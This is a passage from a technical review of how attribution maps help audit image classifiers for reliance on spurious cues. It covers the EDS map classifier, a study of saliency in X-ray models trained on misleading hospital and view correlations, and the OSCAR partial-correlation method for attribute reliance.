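The maps may contain more evidence than people or simple similarity measures can extract. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 normal networks and 100 that relied on a cue (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image). They trained a separate classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind had produced a map. They tested it on maps that the remaining 60 networks produced for new images, so it couldn't succeed by memorising individual networks.

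With IG maps of simple flat shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the cue. With pictures of 3D shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time. It was almost as accurate on 3D pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it, although people could see no obvious difference in those maps.

The calculation for the anomaly score may explain why a trained classifier can succeed where a distance fails: the classifier can learn the direction in which the cue shifts the maps, while a distance adds up the retraining variation over the whole map. If retraining variation of length s were spread evenly over all directions of a 224-by-224 map, its standard deviation in any one direction would be s/224. A shift of 0.2s would barely change the distance, but it would be about 45 standard deviations in the cue's direction. Real variation is not evenly spread,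 so the classifier's advantage would be smaller but could still be large.

Cardozo and colleagues also showed that structural similarity can perform poorly in these tests. In an artificial example using images without the cue, the similarity between maps from altered and normal networks was 0.991 for ideal maps and 0.996 for random noise. Their classifier scored 82% on the ideal maps and 51% on the noise.

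However, the classifier learned from labelled examples of networks with the same cue it had to detect. The cue was unknown only in that it didn't have to appear in the image. An auditor with one suspicious network usually has no such examples, and a classifier trained to recognise a square may not recognise another cue. The classifier may also respond to other effects of the different training data.

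### When better maps do not mean better networks

Many auditors look for maps that concentrate on the medically relevant part of an image and treat highlights elsewhere as a warning. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this practice with networks trained on X-ray datasets that contained misleading correlations. In one dataset, 90% of the training patients with enlarged hearts came from one hospital, and the test images reversed this pattern. In another, pneumonia was linked in the same way to the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

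They then trained more networks to ignore areas outside a mask. For enlarged hearts, the mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, and for pneumonia it was a set of boxes drawn by experts. The table gives each network's test score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the overlap between its IG maps and the mask.

| Training | Heart: test score | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: test score | Pneumonia: overlap |
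|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the mask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Penalty if masking changes the network's internal response | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

For pneumonia, the network with the best test score had the lowest overlap, but overlap and test score rose together on artificial images where the misleading cue was a box in a corner. In the X-rays, the hospital or viewing direction may affect the whole image, including the area inside the mask, so a network can use that area and still rely on a misleading cue.

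Viviano and colleagues caution that their datasets were small and the reversals extreme. The pneumonia overlaps are also so low that the ranking between them may mean little. Even so, the result is a good reason not to choose between two networks by how well their maps match an expert's markings.

### Comparing region rankings across three networks

A more recent method, OSCAR (December 2025), compares a network's maps with those of other networks instead of an expert's markings. Achara and colleagues use it to check whether a classifier relies on a suspected attribute, such as a person's gender. They compare the classifier with a reference network trained on balanced data and a network trained to predict the attribute. The method ranks image regions for each network over a whole test set, then compares the rankings.

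Two networks may rank regions similarly only because every network trained on faces relies on the middle of the picture. OSCAR therefore uses the reference network's ranking to predict the rankings of the audited network and the network that predicts the attribute, subtracts these predictions and correlates what remains. A high partial correlation means that the audited network and the attribute network differ from the reference network in similar ways.

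In one experiment, the audited ResNet50 learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 faces. All but 50 of them were either blond women or men with other hair colours. With Grad-CAM maps, the partial correlation was 0.96. In similar experiments that linked a disease to sex, it was about 0.91 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans.

The correlation also fell as the fault weakened. As the researchers raised the share of training images that broke the pattern to 40%, the correlation dropped to around zero for chest X-rays and became negative for faces, while accuracy for the worst-affected group rose. This trend is better evidence than a single comparison between a normal and an altered network. The negative values are harder to interpret, because a network trained on nearly balanced data should differ from the reference network mostly through variation from retraining.

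Achara and colleagues then reduced the weight of the suspect regions inside the network and increased the weight of regions linked to the actual task. On faces, the ResNet50's accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 21% to 75%. When they moved the same weights to other places, the accuracy stayed at 21% on average, so the location mattered. On chest X-rays, the accuracy rose only from 26% to 30% for the ResNet50 and fell slightly for an InceptionV3. The cues in the X-rays may be spread over much of the image.

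The reported significance levels are probably overstated because the test shuffles the regions as if they were independent. The regions outnumber the 49 cells of a ResNet50's Grad-CAM map, so neighbouring regions share much of their attribution.

Denain and Steinhardt's 2022 results cover only ResNet-50s. Achara and colleagues also tried OSCAR on a vision transformer, using a form of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention layers, and report similar behaviour. OSCAR requires labels for the suspected attribute, whatever the architecture. It can locate a gender cue in an image without labels for its position, but an auditor who doesn't suspect gender has no reason to train the network that predicts it.
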